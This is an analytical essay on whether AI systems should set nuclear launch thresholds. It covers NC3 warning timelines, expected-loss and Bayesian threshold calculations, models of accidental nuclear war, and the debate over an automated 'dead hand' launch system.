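# Whether AI Systems Should Set Nuclear Launch Thresholds, and How Such Thresholds Could Be Audited for Bias

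## What a nuclear launch threshold is and who sets it now

A nuclear launch threshold is the point at which evidence of an attack, or some other provocation, is considered enough to justify launching nuclear weapons. Every state with nuclear weapons has a threshold, even if it is unwritten. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) raises the question of whether a machine should set the threshold, and how people could check it for bias if one did. No state has publicly acknowledged letting a modern AI system set its threshold, but software already sets some smaller thresholds in the chain of events that leads to a launch order.

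Specialists call that chain nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The term covers the sensors, computers, links, people and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. Far more is public about the American system than about the Russian or Chinese ones, so most of the detail below is about the American system.

### Three thresholds

The phrase "launch threshold" can mean three different things.

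The detection threshold is the signal level at which a warning system reports a possible attack. A threshold set too low produces false alarms, and one set too high misses real launches. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, Hayes (2026) examined a 2011 document from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for US nuclear forces. The document lists aurora, solar glare and interference among the things that a sensor can mistake for a missile. It describes the balance between catching launches and issuing false reports as adjustable, but cautions that false reports can't be eliminated. STRATCOM strikes that balance differently for different users. For short-range missiles aimed at troops in the field, commanders have adopted "assured" warning, which puts speed first and accepts more false reports. Warning of a strike on North America has to be "unambiguous".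 Satellites supply data for both kinds of warning, but the standards differ because the consequences of a mistake differ.

The decision threshold is the probability of a real attack above which officers advise a launch or a leader orders one. A president who would launch at 95 per cent confidence but not at 90 has a threshold between those figures. No US president has published one, and quite possibly none has ever thought in such terms.

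The doctrinal threshold is the kind of provocation that a state treats as justifying nuclear use. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026; a different author, despite the similar name) describes three possible American responses to a large nuclear strike: launch once sensors have confirmed the attack, wait for the first detonations, or "ride out" the whole attack before replying. US war plans contain elements of all three, and the government is deliberately vague about which would prevail. Better sensors would not settle this, because two presidents could be equally sure that missiles were in the air and still disagree about whether that was reason enough to launch.

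Different people control each threshold. Engineers build the detection threshold into sensors and software, while an office within the STRATCOM warning system uses review boards to control procedures and changes to the architecture. Political leaders and war planners shape doctrine. The president alone makes the decision. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, nobody else has to approve the order, and nobody can call it back if the alarm turns out to be false.

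These questions are most pressing under launch on warning, which means launching after sensors report an attack but before the warheads land. Blair (2020) writes in *Loose Cannons* that this requires early detection, a quick presidential decision and rapid launch by the commanders of the weapons. In a 1968 history collected by the National Security Archive (2019), Strategic Air Command favoured firing on warning because Soviet submarine missiles might destroy American missiles in their silos. The option entered US war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Sources define the related term "launch under attack" differently. The Nuclear Threat Initiative uses it to mean firing before impact, while Hays uses it to mean firing after the first detonations.

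### From the satellite to the order

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, gives the fullest public timetable in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). It follows a Russian missile attack minute by minute. In the table, NORAD is the joint US-Canadian command that assesses threats to North American airspace.

| Minutes after launch | What happens | Whose judgement counts |
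|---|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust plume and sends the data to warning centres | Software, which separates plumes from background |
| 4 | Warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM must report no, medium or high confidence in a threat | Officers |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and call advisers into a conference | Officers, under a standing procedure |
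| 9–10 | The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat and the options, and makes a recommendation | The commander |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; teams confirm the attack and computers update the predicted targets | Software and officers |
| 10–17 | The president hears updates and deliberates | The president |
| 17–17.5 | The president chooses an option and proves their identity with a code | The president |
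| 18–20 | The Pentagon war room sends the launch order | Officers, carrying out the order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order, unlock the missiles and send launch signals | Crews, carrying out the order |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos | |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads detonate | |

The president therefore has about seven minutes between the end of the briefing and the order. If the radars detect the missiles at minute 10, the president has radar evidence for nearly all of that time; if they detect them at minute 15, only for the last two minutes. Other attacks allow less time. Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for intercontinental missiles and only minutes for some submarine-launched or hypersonic weapons. Blair adds that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast would probably escape detection for their whole flight, which no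 adjustment to downstream software could fix. The timetable is one expert's reconstruction, and a real conference could go less smoothly, since Blair notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time even in exercises.

The main protection against a false alarm is "dual phenomenology", the military's term for the rule that two kinds of sensor, working on different physical principles, should agree that an attack is under way. Satellites detect heat and radars detect reflected radio waves, so sunlight that causes a false reading in one should not cause one in the other. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* describes this agreement as a requirement for retaliation. Hayes places it earlier, as part of how STRATCOM grades the threat from a possible missile. In both accounts, the rule does not govern the first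 steps. The confidence report is due at minute 4, when in Blair's scenario only the satellites have detected anything, and Hays thinks that satellite data alone might be enough to wake the president. The president also has sole authority to launch, so the rule seems to be more a standard for advising the president than a limit on that authority.

Cold War false alarms are one reason the short timetable worries people. In its defence act for fiscal year 2019, Congress called for a study of ways to give the president more time to decide. The result was *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, by Chambers, Warden and colleagues.

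Software has set thresholds at the front of this chain for more than half a century. According to Hays, the first American missile-warning radars, which date from around 1960, used automated processing to pick possible missiles out of cluttered returns. By the 1970s, warning satellites were automatically recognising the infrared signature of a missile plume. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes present systems as rule-based, with software that identifies a launch and its trajectory, then passes the result to human operators for validation. The operators can question only the alerts they receive, so they have no occasion to question a signal that the software has already discarded.

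Much less is public about Russia and China. An older National Security Archive briefing reports that the Soviet Union adopted a launch-on-warning posture for its land-based missiles and that Russia kept it after the Cold War. According to a December 2025 Pentagon report cited by the Jamestown Foundation, China uses large radars and infrared satellites to detect incoming missiles so that it can strike back before the first warheads detonate. This American judgement of Chinese capability and intention leaves open how sure Chinese officers would have to be that an attack was under way, and how much of that judgement they leave to software.

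### What AI does in NC3, and what officials plan

Most of the AI in the American system is old-fashioned. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarised a workshop of 30 specialists from government, universities and think tanks. The specialists said existing AI was mainly in early warning and signal processing, and described it as programmed rules. They were unsure whether the government was considering generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, and knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for judging a proposal to add more AI.

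Newer tools are starting to play peripheral roles. Mishra and Reiner describe Pathfinder, a NORAD system that combines data from more than 300 sensors, previously held in separate systems, into a single picture. Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. To reduce false tracks, it uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether the object is likely to be a missile. If the Space Force relies on such a tool, training data will determine a part of the detection threshold that once came from a rule an engineer could read.

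Officials have been fairly open about how they want to use AI next. *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (TWZ, 2025) covered a conference that year where Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command proposed using AI to find the fastest and safest route for a message from the president to the forces, and Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using it to predict maintenance needs. In 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, said that staff might need a couple of hours to tell a president how to carry out a request, and that AI could help them return with options in minutes. All three described AI as supporting human decisions, in line with several governments' pledges of human control. More recently, TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging nuclear missiles* described a plan for a single AI interface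 to the Minuteman III's maintenance data, which is now spread over some 60 systems.

The Pentagon went further in September 2026, when the Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026) invited companies to offer AI that combines radar, satellite and intelligence data on space and missile threats. New data must reach the display within five seconds, and preferably within two. The software should issue alerts with confidence scores that can feed workflows in which an analyst takes part, a person supervises, or the process runs automatically. The request does not mention nuclear launch decisions, and *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the project as missile defence. But warning and defence share sensors, and someone can attach a threshold to a confidence score. Hays finds that the United States has so far made no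 explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

### Four degrees of delegation

"Using AI in nuclear command" covers everything from scheduling repairs to firing missiles. Where launch thresholds are concerned, there are four degrees of delegation:

1. AI informs. Software filters, combines or classifies data, and people judge what the data mean. Pathfinder belongs here.
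2. AI recommends. Software proposes or ranks courses of action and a person chooses. Cotton's faster options would belong here if software did the ranking.
3. AI sets the threshold and a person acts on it. Software determines how much evidence is enough and signals when the evidence has reached that level. A person still has to give the order.
4. AI sets the threshold and launches. No human decision stands between the assessment and the weapon.

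The dispute is mainly about degrees 3 and 4, while most current practice involves degrees 1 and 2. Hays's risk ratings roughly follow this division, with maintenance and routine monitoring rated low, and strikes without human authorisation and launch-on-warning decisions based on opaque models rated high. But the high-risk group also includes crisis advice that people treat as authoritative because they are short of time, in which case a system that officially only makes recommendations has set the threshold in practice.

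An AI system that only supplies information, with no authority to act, can still set a military operation in motion. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, recounts a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to produce an intelligence report in the spring of 2026. US forces quickly prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East that, according to the intelligence report, was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The episode took place outside NC3, and Biddle's claim that it nearly led to war is a judgement about what might have happened.

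### What "bias" means here

A launch threshold is biased if it is systematically shifted by something that should not affect it, or by an assumption that nobody has examined. The word "bias" has three senses, and a system can be unbiased in one sense but badly biased in another.

Statistical bias is error that tends to go in one direction. If a warning system assigns a 30 per cent probability of attack to a certain kind of signal, but only 3 per cent of such signals come from attacks, it overestimates the probability of attack. Decisions based on its estimates would then be biased too, even if the decision threshold were sensible. Random errors that cancel out over many cases are a different problem, although a single one could be just as deadly.

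A system can also respond to irrelevant features. Its assessment might rise or fall with the angle of the sun, the order in which reports arrive or the wording of a summary, none of which indicates whether missiles are flying. People sometimes disagree about which features are irrelevant. The STRATCOM instruction uses a missile's direction and location to separate threatening launches from harmless ones, which is reasonable. But whether the same radar track should look more alarming because of the country that launched it depends on beliefs about that country, which may be out of date.

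The remaining sense is a hidden value judgement. Setting any threshold means judging how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed attack. STRATCOM made two such judgements and wrote them down as "assured" and "unambiguous" warning. In a machine-learning system, the equivalent choice may be a setting that determines how heavily training penalises a missed missile compared with a false track. An engineer can choose that setting without consulting anyone who would answer for the result. Testing whether the system's probabilities are accurate would not reveal the choice, because accurate probabilities are compatible with any view of which mistake is worse.

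## How a launch threshold is calculated, and what moves it

A launch threshold depends on how bad it would be to launch on a false alarm, compared with waiting while real missiles approached. Decision theory turns that comparison into a short formula, but sensors cannot measure most of its inputs.

### The expected-loss threshold

Let p be the probability that the attack is real. Let F be the loss from launching on a false alarm, which would mean starting a nuclear war by mistake. Let W be the extra loss from waiting when the attack is real. W leaves out the damage that the attack would do in any case. Call that damage L, and there are four possible losses:

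| | The attack is real | The alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | L | F |
| Wait | L + W | 0 |

Launching has an expected loss of pL + (1 − p)F, and waiting has an expected loss of p(L + W). The term pL appears in both, so it cancels. Launching therefore lowers the expected loss only if pW is greater than (1 − p)F, which is the same as saying:

p > F / (F + W)

The fraction on the right is the decision threshold. If F and W are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If F is 99 times W, it is 0.99, and a president who is 98 per cent sure of an attack should still wait.

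W includes only the harm that launching early would prevent, which may be much less than the total harm of the attack. A strike on American cities might kill tens of millions of people, but if launching early would save none of them, their deaths belong in L and don't affect the threshold. As W shrinks towards zero, the threshold approaches 1. A country whose weapons and leaders can survive a first strike loses little by waiting, so it should be almost certain that an attack is real before it launches early. If an early launch would make even a real attack worse, perhaps by provoking a second wave, W is negative and no degree of certainty would justify launching early.

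Much of the argument over launch on warning is about the size of W. The Nautilus Institute's *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* sets out the old case against waiting, which is that nobody could be certain an attack would not paralyse NC3, and that even if enough of the system survived to retaliate, the retaliation would be much less effective. Critics think W is tiny. An article from the Future of Life Institute argues that submarines already provide deterrence, so land-based missiles on alert add risk without adding protection. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) finds "no appreciable benefits to national security" in the rapid-launch option. If the critics are right, the threshold is so close to 1 that a warning system would rarely, if ever, reach it.

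The formula also treats each alarm as an isolated event, but a government choosing a standing policy has to consider whether the policy would deter attacks or frighten an opponent into attacking first.

An economist at the RAND Corporation worked on that problem early in the missile age. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, asked how likely Soviet leaders would have to think an American attack was before they preferred to strike first. Ellsberg named this probability the "critical risk". It depends on how Soviet leaders value three outcomes:

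critical risk = (no war − striking first) / (no war − being struck first)

The critical risk is F / (F + W), where F is the value lost by starting an unnecessary war and W is the advantage of striking first over being struck first. In an invented example, no war scores 0 and being struck first scores −100. If striking first would still bring devastating retaliation and therefore scores −95, the critical risk is 0.95. If the opponent's weapons are so exposed that striking first scores only −20, the critical risk falls to 0.2. Ellsberg warned that at that level a strike could look rational even on ambiguous evidence "of the sort generated periodically by any warning system".

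One country's weapons purchases can therefore move another's threshold. Ellsberg's example was a proposal to put unprotected American missiles in Europe. Soviet forces could have destroyed them easily, so the missiles would hardly have worsened the outcome of a Soviet first strike. But they would have made it much worse for the Soviet Union to be struck first, and so would have lowered the Soviet critical risk. Submarines and hardened or mobile missiles raise the other side's critical risk, provided they do not greatly improve their owner's ability to strike first. Ellsberg was concerned with an attack that might come at some point in a given period, while launch on warning concerns missiles that may already be in flight. The same fraction applies to both decisions.

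The threshold also depends on how much time is left. When the launch deadline is still ten minutes away, waiting another minute does little harm and may bring more evidence. A sensible threshold would therefore start near 1 and fall to F/(F + W) only at the deadline. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, estimated how much time the president would have after a second kind of sensor confirmed an attack. With three minutes set aside for carrying out the launch order, the president would have 17 to 21 minutes for intercontinental missiles, but only zero to three for missiles from submarines. If the order took six minutes, which Marsh thought more realistic, the submarine case left no time at all. Blair's timetable leaves less time even for intercontinental missiles, because it allows longer for the briefing and for getting the missiles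 out of their silos. Requiring a second sensor would therefore do little to hinder a launch in response to intercontinental missiles, but it may rule out launching before impact if the missiles come from submarines.

### From an alarm to a probability

To compare an alarm with the threshold, someone needs a value for p. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can supply one. It starts from the prior, which is the probability of an attack before the latest evidence comes in. It then applies the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable that evidence is if the attack is real than if it is not. The rule is simplest when written in odds:

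odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example do not describe any real sensor. Suppose that the prior is one in a million, and that a sensor has a 0.99 probability of detecting an attack and a 0.001 probability of giving an alarm when there is no attack. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is 0.99 divided by 0.001, or 990. One alarm raises the probability of an attack to only about 0.1 per cent. In a million periods, one of which contains an attack, the sensor will almost certainly detect the attack but will also give about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real.

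A second alarm, from an independent sensor of the same quality, multiplies the odds by 990 again and brings the probability of an attack to about 50 per cent. But suppose the second sensor repeats the first sensor's false alarms half the time. The second alarm is then only about twice as likely in a real attack as after a false first alarm, and the two alarms together bring the probability of an attack to about 0.2 per cent. In a crisis, the prior probability might be one in a thousand.

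| Evidence | Probability of attack, prior of one in a million | Probability of attack, prior of one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.1% | 50% |
| Two alarms, independent sensors | 50% | 99.9% |
| Two alarms, second sensor repeats half of the first one's errors | 0.2% | 66% |

At a threshold of 0.99, two independent alarms during a crisis is the only one of these six cases that justifies a launch. If F were 9,999 times W, the threshold would be 0.9999 and none of the six would justify one. The prior, the assumption of independence and the relative losses can each change whether a launch is justified. Engineers could test each sensor separately for years without learning any of the three.

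The two priors are also higher than they look, because each is the probability of an attack within a particular length of time. If that length is half an hour, roughly the flight time of an intercontinental missile, a constant prior of one in a million implies an attack every 57 years on average, and the crisis prior of one in a thousand implies one about every three weeks. An official who entered the crisis prior would be predicting that a three-week crisis was more likely than not to bring a nuclear attack, perhaps without realising it.

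Even a weak correlation between the sensors' errors makes two alarms much weaker evidence of an attack. If the second sensor repeats the first one's error only one time in a hundred, the probability of an attack after two peacetime alarms is about 8 per cent instead of 50. The "dual phenomenology" rule makes independence more plausible, but data from both kinds of sensor pass through communication links and command-centre computers, and the same people interpret them. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) lists a faulty computer chip and a training tape loaded at the wrong time among past causes of false alarms. A realistic training tape could show heat and radar evidence that agreed perfectly. Software that merges satellite and radar data into a single assessment could also introduce shared errors that the sensors do not have.

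Analysts have methods for handling such links. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits the attack on Pearl Harbor, models an intelligence analyst who must use independent or correlated signals to decide whether to alert a leader or wait. But the model can only be as good as the estimate of the correlation. Two warning systems rarely err together, so engineers have little direct evidence about such errors.

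The lack of an alarm is also evidence. If one sensor gives an alarm in a crisis but a second sensor that should have seen the attack does not, the probability of an attack in the example falls from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent. This reasoning holds only if the second sensor is working and the missiles are where it could see them. According to Blair, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, NORAD worried that saboteurs might be responsible when a sensor stopped working, and in a nuclear crisis it was prepared to treat an unexplained outage as a positive sign of attack. The lack of a report could therefore count as strong evidence against an attack or as evidence for one, depending on whether officers thought the sensor was working.

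The detection threshold also affects the calculation. Suppose engineers make the sensor more sensitive, so that it catches 99.9 per cent of attacks instead of 99 but gives ten times as many false alarms. The likelihood ratio of an alarm drops from 990 to about 100, and a single peacetime alarm now implies a 0.01 per cent probability of attack. A decision threshold expressed as a probability can stay the same, because the updated p accounts for the change. But if the rule is "launch if two sensors agree", engineers who alter the sensors' settings also change how much evidence the rule requires, even though its wording stays the same.

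Combining Bayes' rule with the loss formula gives the likelihood ratio that the evidence must exceed to justify a launch:

required likelihood ratio = (F / W) × (odds against an attack before the evidence)

If F is 99 times W and the prior probability of an attack is one in a million, the evidence must be about 99 million times more likely in a real attack than in a false alarm to meet the launch threshold. Two independent alarms in the example are together only 980,100 times more likely in a real attack.

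In *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, Standley, Nuño and Sharpe of the US National Defense University tried to supply numbers for such a test from records of wars between 1816 and 2007. They estimated both the yearly chance of attack on NATO countries, which they put at 8.8 per cent, and the number of people such wars kill. They concluded that no achievable false-alarm rate could justify launching on warning if the retaliation might be of any size. In their analysis, acting on warning made sense only if the sensors could put an upper limit on the attack, for instance by confirming that just ten missiles were coming.

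That conclusion is useful because it implies that warning systems must count missiles as well as detect them. The inputs are much less reliable. Many of the wars used to estimate the 8.8 per cent took place before missiles existed, and the losses are combat deaths, which would leave out most of the people a nuclear war would kill. The estimate is also annual, and spread evenly over the year it comes to about five in a million for each half-hour. Comparing the annual figure directly with a sensor's false-alarm rate over a few minutes would therefore make an attack look far too likely.

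### How a crisis changes the evidence required

American warning procedures counted the prior probability of an attack as evidence of one. According to Blair, as quoted by Barrett and colleagues, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, which was its general view of how likely the Soviet Union was to attack. Positive signs from any two of the three were enough for a high-confidence assessment. In a severe crisis, strategic intelligence would already be positive, so one false alarm from one type of sensor could have been enough.

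Giving intelligence that much weight is defensible, because in the example, moving from the peacetime prior to the crisis prior multiplies the odds of an attack by about 1,000, almost exactly as much as one more alarm does. But the two-out-of-three rule would label a crisis plus one alarm "high confidence", even though the probability of an attack would be only about 50 per cent. A president might also count the crisis twice, first through the assessment, which already includes it, and again by reflecting that relations with Moscow are terrible and an attack would be no surprise.

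Blair (1993), in *The logic of accidental nuclear war*, applied Bayes' rule to a leader who receives a series of warnings. Each updated probability becomes the prior for the next report, so a leader who already fears an attack needs fewer reports to be convinced. This reasoning is correct if every report brings new information, but if the reports all trace back to one fault, the leader grows more confident without learning anything. Blair also judged that warning systems of questionable reliability, combined with command systems highly vulnerable to attack, made accidental escalation in a crisis more likely than people generally recognised.

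A crisis can also change how willing leaders are to act on a given probability. Barrett argues in the RAND paper *False Alarms, True Dangers?* that leaders are more predisposed to launch on an apparent warning when tension is high. This could be reasonable if the crisis had made their forces more vulnerable and so increased W. If W has not changed, they are accepting a greater risk of starting a war by mistake.

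### Models of accidental nuclear war

Several researchers have estimated how often a false alarm would lead to a launch. Because their models take a launch rule as given, they show how much the frequency of accidents depends on the rule but not where the threshold ought to be. *Warning Systems and Defense Policy* (Paté-Cornell and Neu, 1985), for example, models the reliability of the American warning system to compare four response policies, including launch on impact and launch under attack.

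Marsh's thesis compared two rules for launching before the warheads land, both of which are launch on warning in the broad sense. Under the first, which Marsh called launch-on-warning, the president could launch on evidence from one kind of sensor. Under the second, launch-under-attack, both satellites and radars had to detect the attack. NORAD data included six serious false alarms, which Marsh treated as one a year. If the president always acted on such an alarm, the first rule would cause an accidental war after about a year. Marsh presented this as a lower bound on the wait, since an alarm would have to last long enough to convince the president.

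For the two-sensor rule, Marsh calculated the chance that a second false alarm would overlap the first by three minutes, the time needed to launch. With a 30-minute missile flight, the second alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. At one alarm a year, the chance of that is 27 divided by the number of minutes in a year, or about 0.00005, so an overlap would take about 19,467 years to occur on average. For submarine missiles, the figure was 58,400 years. Marsh regarded these as minimum waiting times because some overlapping alarms would come from the same kind of sensor and would not satisfy the rule.

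The large numbers depend on false alarms occurring independently. If one false alarm in a hundred affected both kinds of sensor at once, a double alarm would occur about once a century. Marsh's data give some reason to worry about shared failures. In each of the six cases, staff at the sensor sites reported no sign of a launch, so the errors arose somewhere between the sensors and the command centre's displays. The alarms are therefore mainly evidence of how often the equipment shared by satellites and radars fails, and give little indication of how often the sensors themselves make mistakes. All six occurred between 1978 and 1980, and none in the next three years, which fits Marsh's account of a system that improved after its failures better than it fits a constant rate.

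Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, also used NORAD data but reached a more alarming estimate: about a 50 per cent chance, during a lengthy crisis, of a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. They assumed that the superpowers had adopted launch on warning, and argued that short missile flight times would otherwise leave almost no time for a decision. The implied chance of war is lower, because the estimate applies only if there is a lengthy crisis, and even then a leader could refuse to launch.

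Much of the difference from Marsh comes from which events count as dangerous. In earlier work, Sennott and Crissey counted the conferences that officers call to evaluate possible threats, of which there were between 43 and 255 a year. They assumed war would follow if officers took too long to resolve one. Marsh objected that most of these conferences were routine and should not count as false alarms. But an alarm that is harmless when officers have ten minutes may be dangerous when they have five, so its length matters as well as its cause.

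Barrett and colleagues give a formula for the chance that an alarm is still unresolved at the deadline, a part of their model that they adapted from Marsh and from Wallace and colleagues. The chance is e^(−w/y), where w is the number of minutes left before the deadline and y is the average number of minutes officers take to resolve an alarm. In an invented case with 200 alarms a year and an average of one minute to resolve each, a five-minute deadline would leave slightly more than one alarm a year unresolved, and a ten-minute deadline would leave about one every 110 years. A modest change in missile flight times can therefore matter more than a large improvement in sensors.

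The model by Barrett and colleagues covers the United States and Russia and uses a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. In calm periods, a war by mistake requires a false alarm serious enough for a threat assessment, promotion of that alarm to a conference with the president, and a decision to launch. In a crisis, an unresolved alarm from one kind of sensor can also start the sequence. Barrett and colleagues used the NORAD figures for 1977 to 1983 and assumed that Russian systems behaved much like American ones. They put the most likely chance of a crisis at 2 per cent a year and assumed each crisis would last 13 to 30 days, based on the Cuban missile crisis. They ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs.

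| Estimated chance of inadvertent US–Russian nuclear war per year | If leaders might launch in calm periods or crises | If leaders would launch only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90 per cent range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |
| Median if both countries credibly keep missile submarines far from each other's coasts | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Median if both countries lower their alert levels half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

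In the main version of the model, crises occupy well under 1 per cent of the time but account for about half of the risk. The estimates are extremely uncertain, with the top of the main range 350 times the bottom. History does little to narrow them, because 37 years without an inadvertent war would count statistically only against an average annual risk above 8 per cent.

The weakest input is the probability that a leader would launch. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one case in which warning data led a leader to consider an immediate nuclear response, and no launch followed. For such probabilities, they began by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updated on the cases in which nothing went wrong. With only one case, this gives an average launch probability of one in three, which reflects the lack of data far more than any knowledge of how presidents behave. The method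 also partly cancels out the benefit of having fewer false alarms. If false alarms were rarer than the NORAD figures suggest, officers would have shown restraint on fewer occasions, so the model would assign a higher probability to each alarm reaching the president.

In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2013) estimated the risk of nuclear war over 66 years from crises, accidents or misperceptions, and conventional wars that turned nuclear. The expected probability over the whole period was above 50 per cent, or roughly 1 per cent a year if the risk was constant. That is similar to the estimate by Barrett and colleagues, but the agreement is weak evidence because Lundgren included more kinds of war, and both estimates rest on a few Cold War events and on judgements about how dangerous they were.

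### Can anyone assign these numbers?

Calculating a threshold may give guesses a false air of precision. No country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so there is no historical frequency to use as a prior. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* states that the evidence may be so thin that the probabilities are "fuzzy", and raises the question of how much this uncertainty should matter when the decision could lead to an accidental nuclear attack. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, collected 60 historical incidents but declined to give them probabilities, because experts disagree about how close each one came to war. The losses are no easier to assign, because someone would have to compare the deaths from an unnecessary nuclear war with the military and political consequences of a weaker retaliation.

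Averaging several guesses does not solve the problem. Suppose officials are 99 per cent confident that the peacetime prior is one in a million, but allow a 1 per cent chance that it is one in a thousand. The average prior is about eleven in a million. Two independent alarms then give a probability of attack of about 92 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if officials had used one in a million alone. The small allowance for the higher estimate causes this increase without any new evidence about the missiles.

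The usual reply is that a launch rule implies numbers even if nobody chooses them. Any rule treats some amount of evidence as enough, so it implies a view of the odds and the losses. Suppose a government orders a launch whenever two sensors agree. With the peacetime numbers above, it would launch when the probability of a real attack was 50 per cent. That makes sense only if starting a nuclear war by mistake is no worse than the extra loss from waiting during a real attack, and few officials would defend that judgement if asked directly. Arms Control Wonk's *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert* (2007) quotes Blair's description of the launch process as "going to war by checklist", and such a checklist contains a threshold even if no number appears on it.

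Ellsberg made a similar point about policymakers who rejected abstract frameworks as too simple and then relied on cruder assumptions they never wrote down. He called the framework "at most" a "machine for asking useful questions" and did not claim that it could make the decision. Intelligence officials have tried such methods openly. The CIA's *Theorem for Prediction* describes how the agency's Office of Current Intelligence used Bayes' rule in 1967 to simulate the analysis of recent crises.

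The reply shows that a launch rule contains hidden judgements, but not that anyone can make them well. It also slightly overstates the case, because nobody can work out the prior and the losses separately from the rule alone. Suppose a system recommends launching only when the evidence is a million times more likely in a real attack than in a false alarm. Its designers might have assumed a prior of one in a million and treated a false launch and a missed attack as equally bad, or assumed a prior of one in a thousand and treated a false launch as 1,000 times worse. Both produce the same rule, so an outsider who saw only the system's recommendations could not tell which the designers had assumed. An auditor would need them to state the prior and the losses separately to learn whether they had overestimated the enemy's hostility or undervalued the harm of a mistaken war.

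## The arguments for and against giving the threshold to a machine

Most specialists who write about AI and nuclear weapons think a machine should not decide when to launch. The best-known exception is a proposal by two American deterrence specialists, and much of the public debate responds to it.

### The "dead hand" proposal

*America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving American leaders too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order. It considered three remedies: building forces that could absorb a first strike, striking first on intelligence that an attack was imminent, and placing missiles close enough to rivals to put them under the same time pressure. It saw drawbacks in all three and proposed a fourth, an AI-based system for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The president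 would approve responses in advance, and the system would detect an attack, choose the response that fitted it and direct the forces. Lowther and McGiffin wrote that, unlike Perimeter, the Soviet system for ensuring retaliation if the leadership died, their system "would determine the response based on its own assessment of the inbound threat".

Field (2019) described the idea in *Strangelove redux* as giving AI control over the launch button. Lowther (2019) complained in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that critics had attacked a straw man. Lowther wrote that time pressure might change the usual order of "detect, decide, direct" to "decide, detect, direct", so that a person would still make the decision, but before the attack.

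*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) describes how this might work. Soon after taking office, a president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data and show the president the option closest to that earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would match the incoming attack to the closest option and authorise the launch itself. A president could switch to automatic during a crisis and tell the adversary so. Lowther and McGiffin say the design avoids giving AI decision-making authority, since the president has already decided.

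But the president's list covers only part of the threshold. It specifies which response goes with which attack, but the president never chooses how sure the system must be that the attack is real. Instead, a design rule requires several algorithms to assess the same data and agree before the system passes the result on. If they disagree, a person steps in. The engineers who decide how readily each algorithm reports a missile would therefore set the decision threshold, perhaps without the president seeing a number.

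### The case for delegation

The argument from speed is that new weapons will leave a president too few minutes to decide, but a machine could decide in that time. On this view, if deterrence depends on a guaranteed response, a machine should make the decision.

Some critics dispute the first premise, that the time to respond is shrinking. Lowther and McGiffin quote an engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might land six minutes after launch. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replies that hypersonic gliders are slower than ordinary intercontinental missiles over long distances, and that cruise missiles fired from submarines have threatened Washington for decades. The defence analyst Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, opposes delegation but agrees that time is shrinking, because gliders can steer around sensors and get much closer before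 they are detected.

Both could be right, because different sensors detect different parts of the flight. A long-range glider is launched on a ballistic missile, so an infrared satellite should detect the exhaust soon after launch, but a radar may not pick up the low-flying glider until late. The president would then get an early alarm but have to wait for confirmation, and a faster decision-maker would not shorten that wait.

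A machine would also save little time. In Blair's timetable for an intercontinental attack, the president's order comes about two to seven minutes after radars detect the missiles. A machine that waited for both satellite and radar data could save at most those minutes. To save more, it would have to launch on satellite data alone. Lowther and McGiffin themselves wrote in 2019 that AI might ease the time pressure only "to a small degree".

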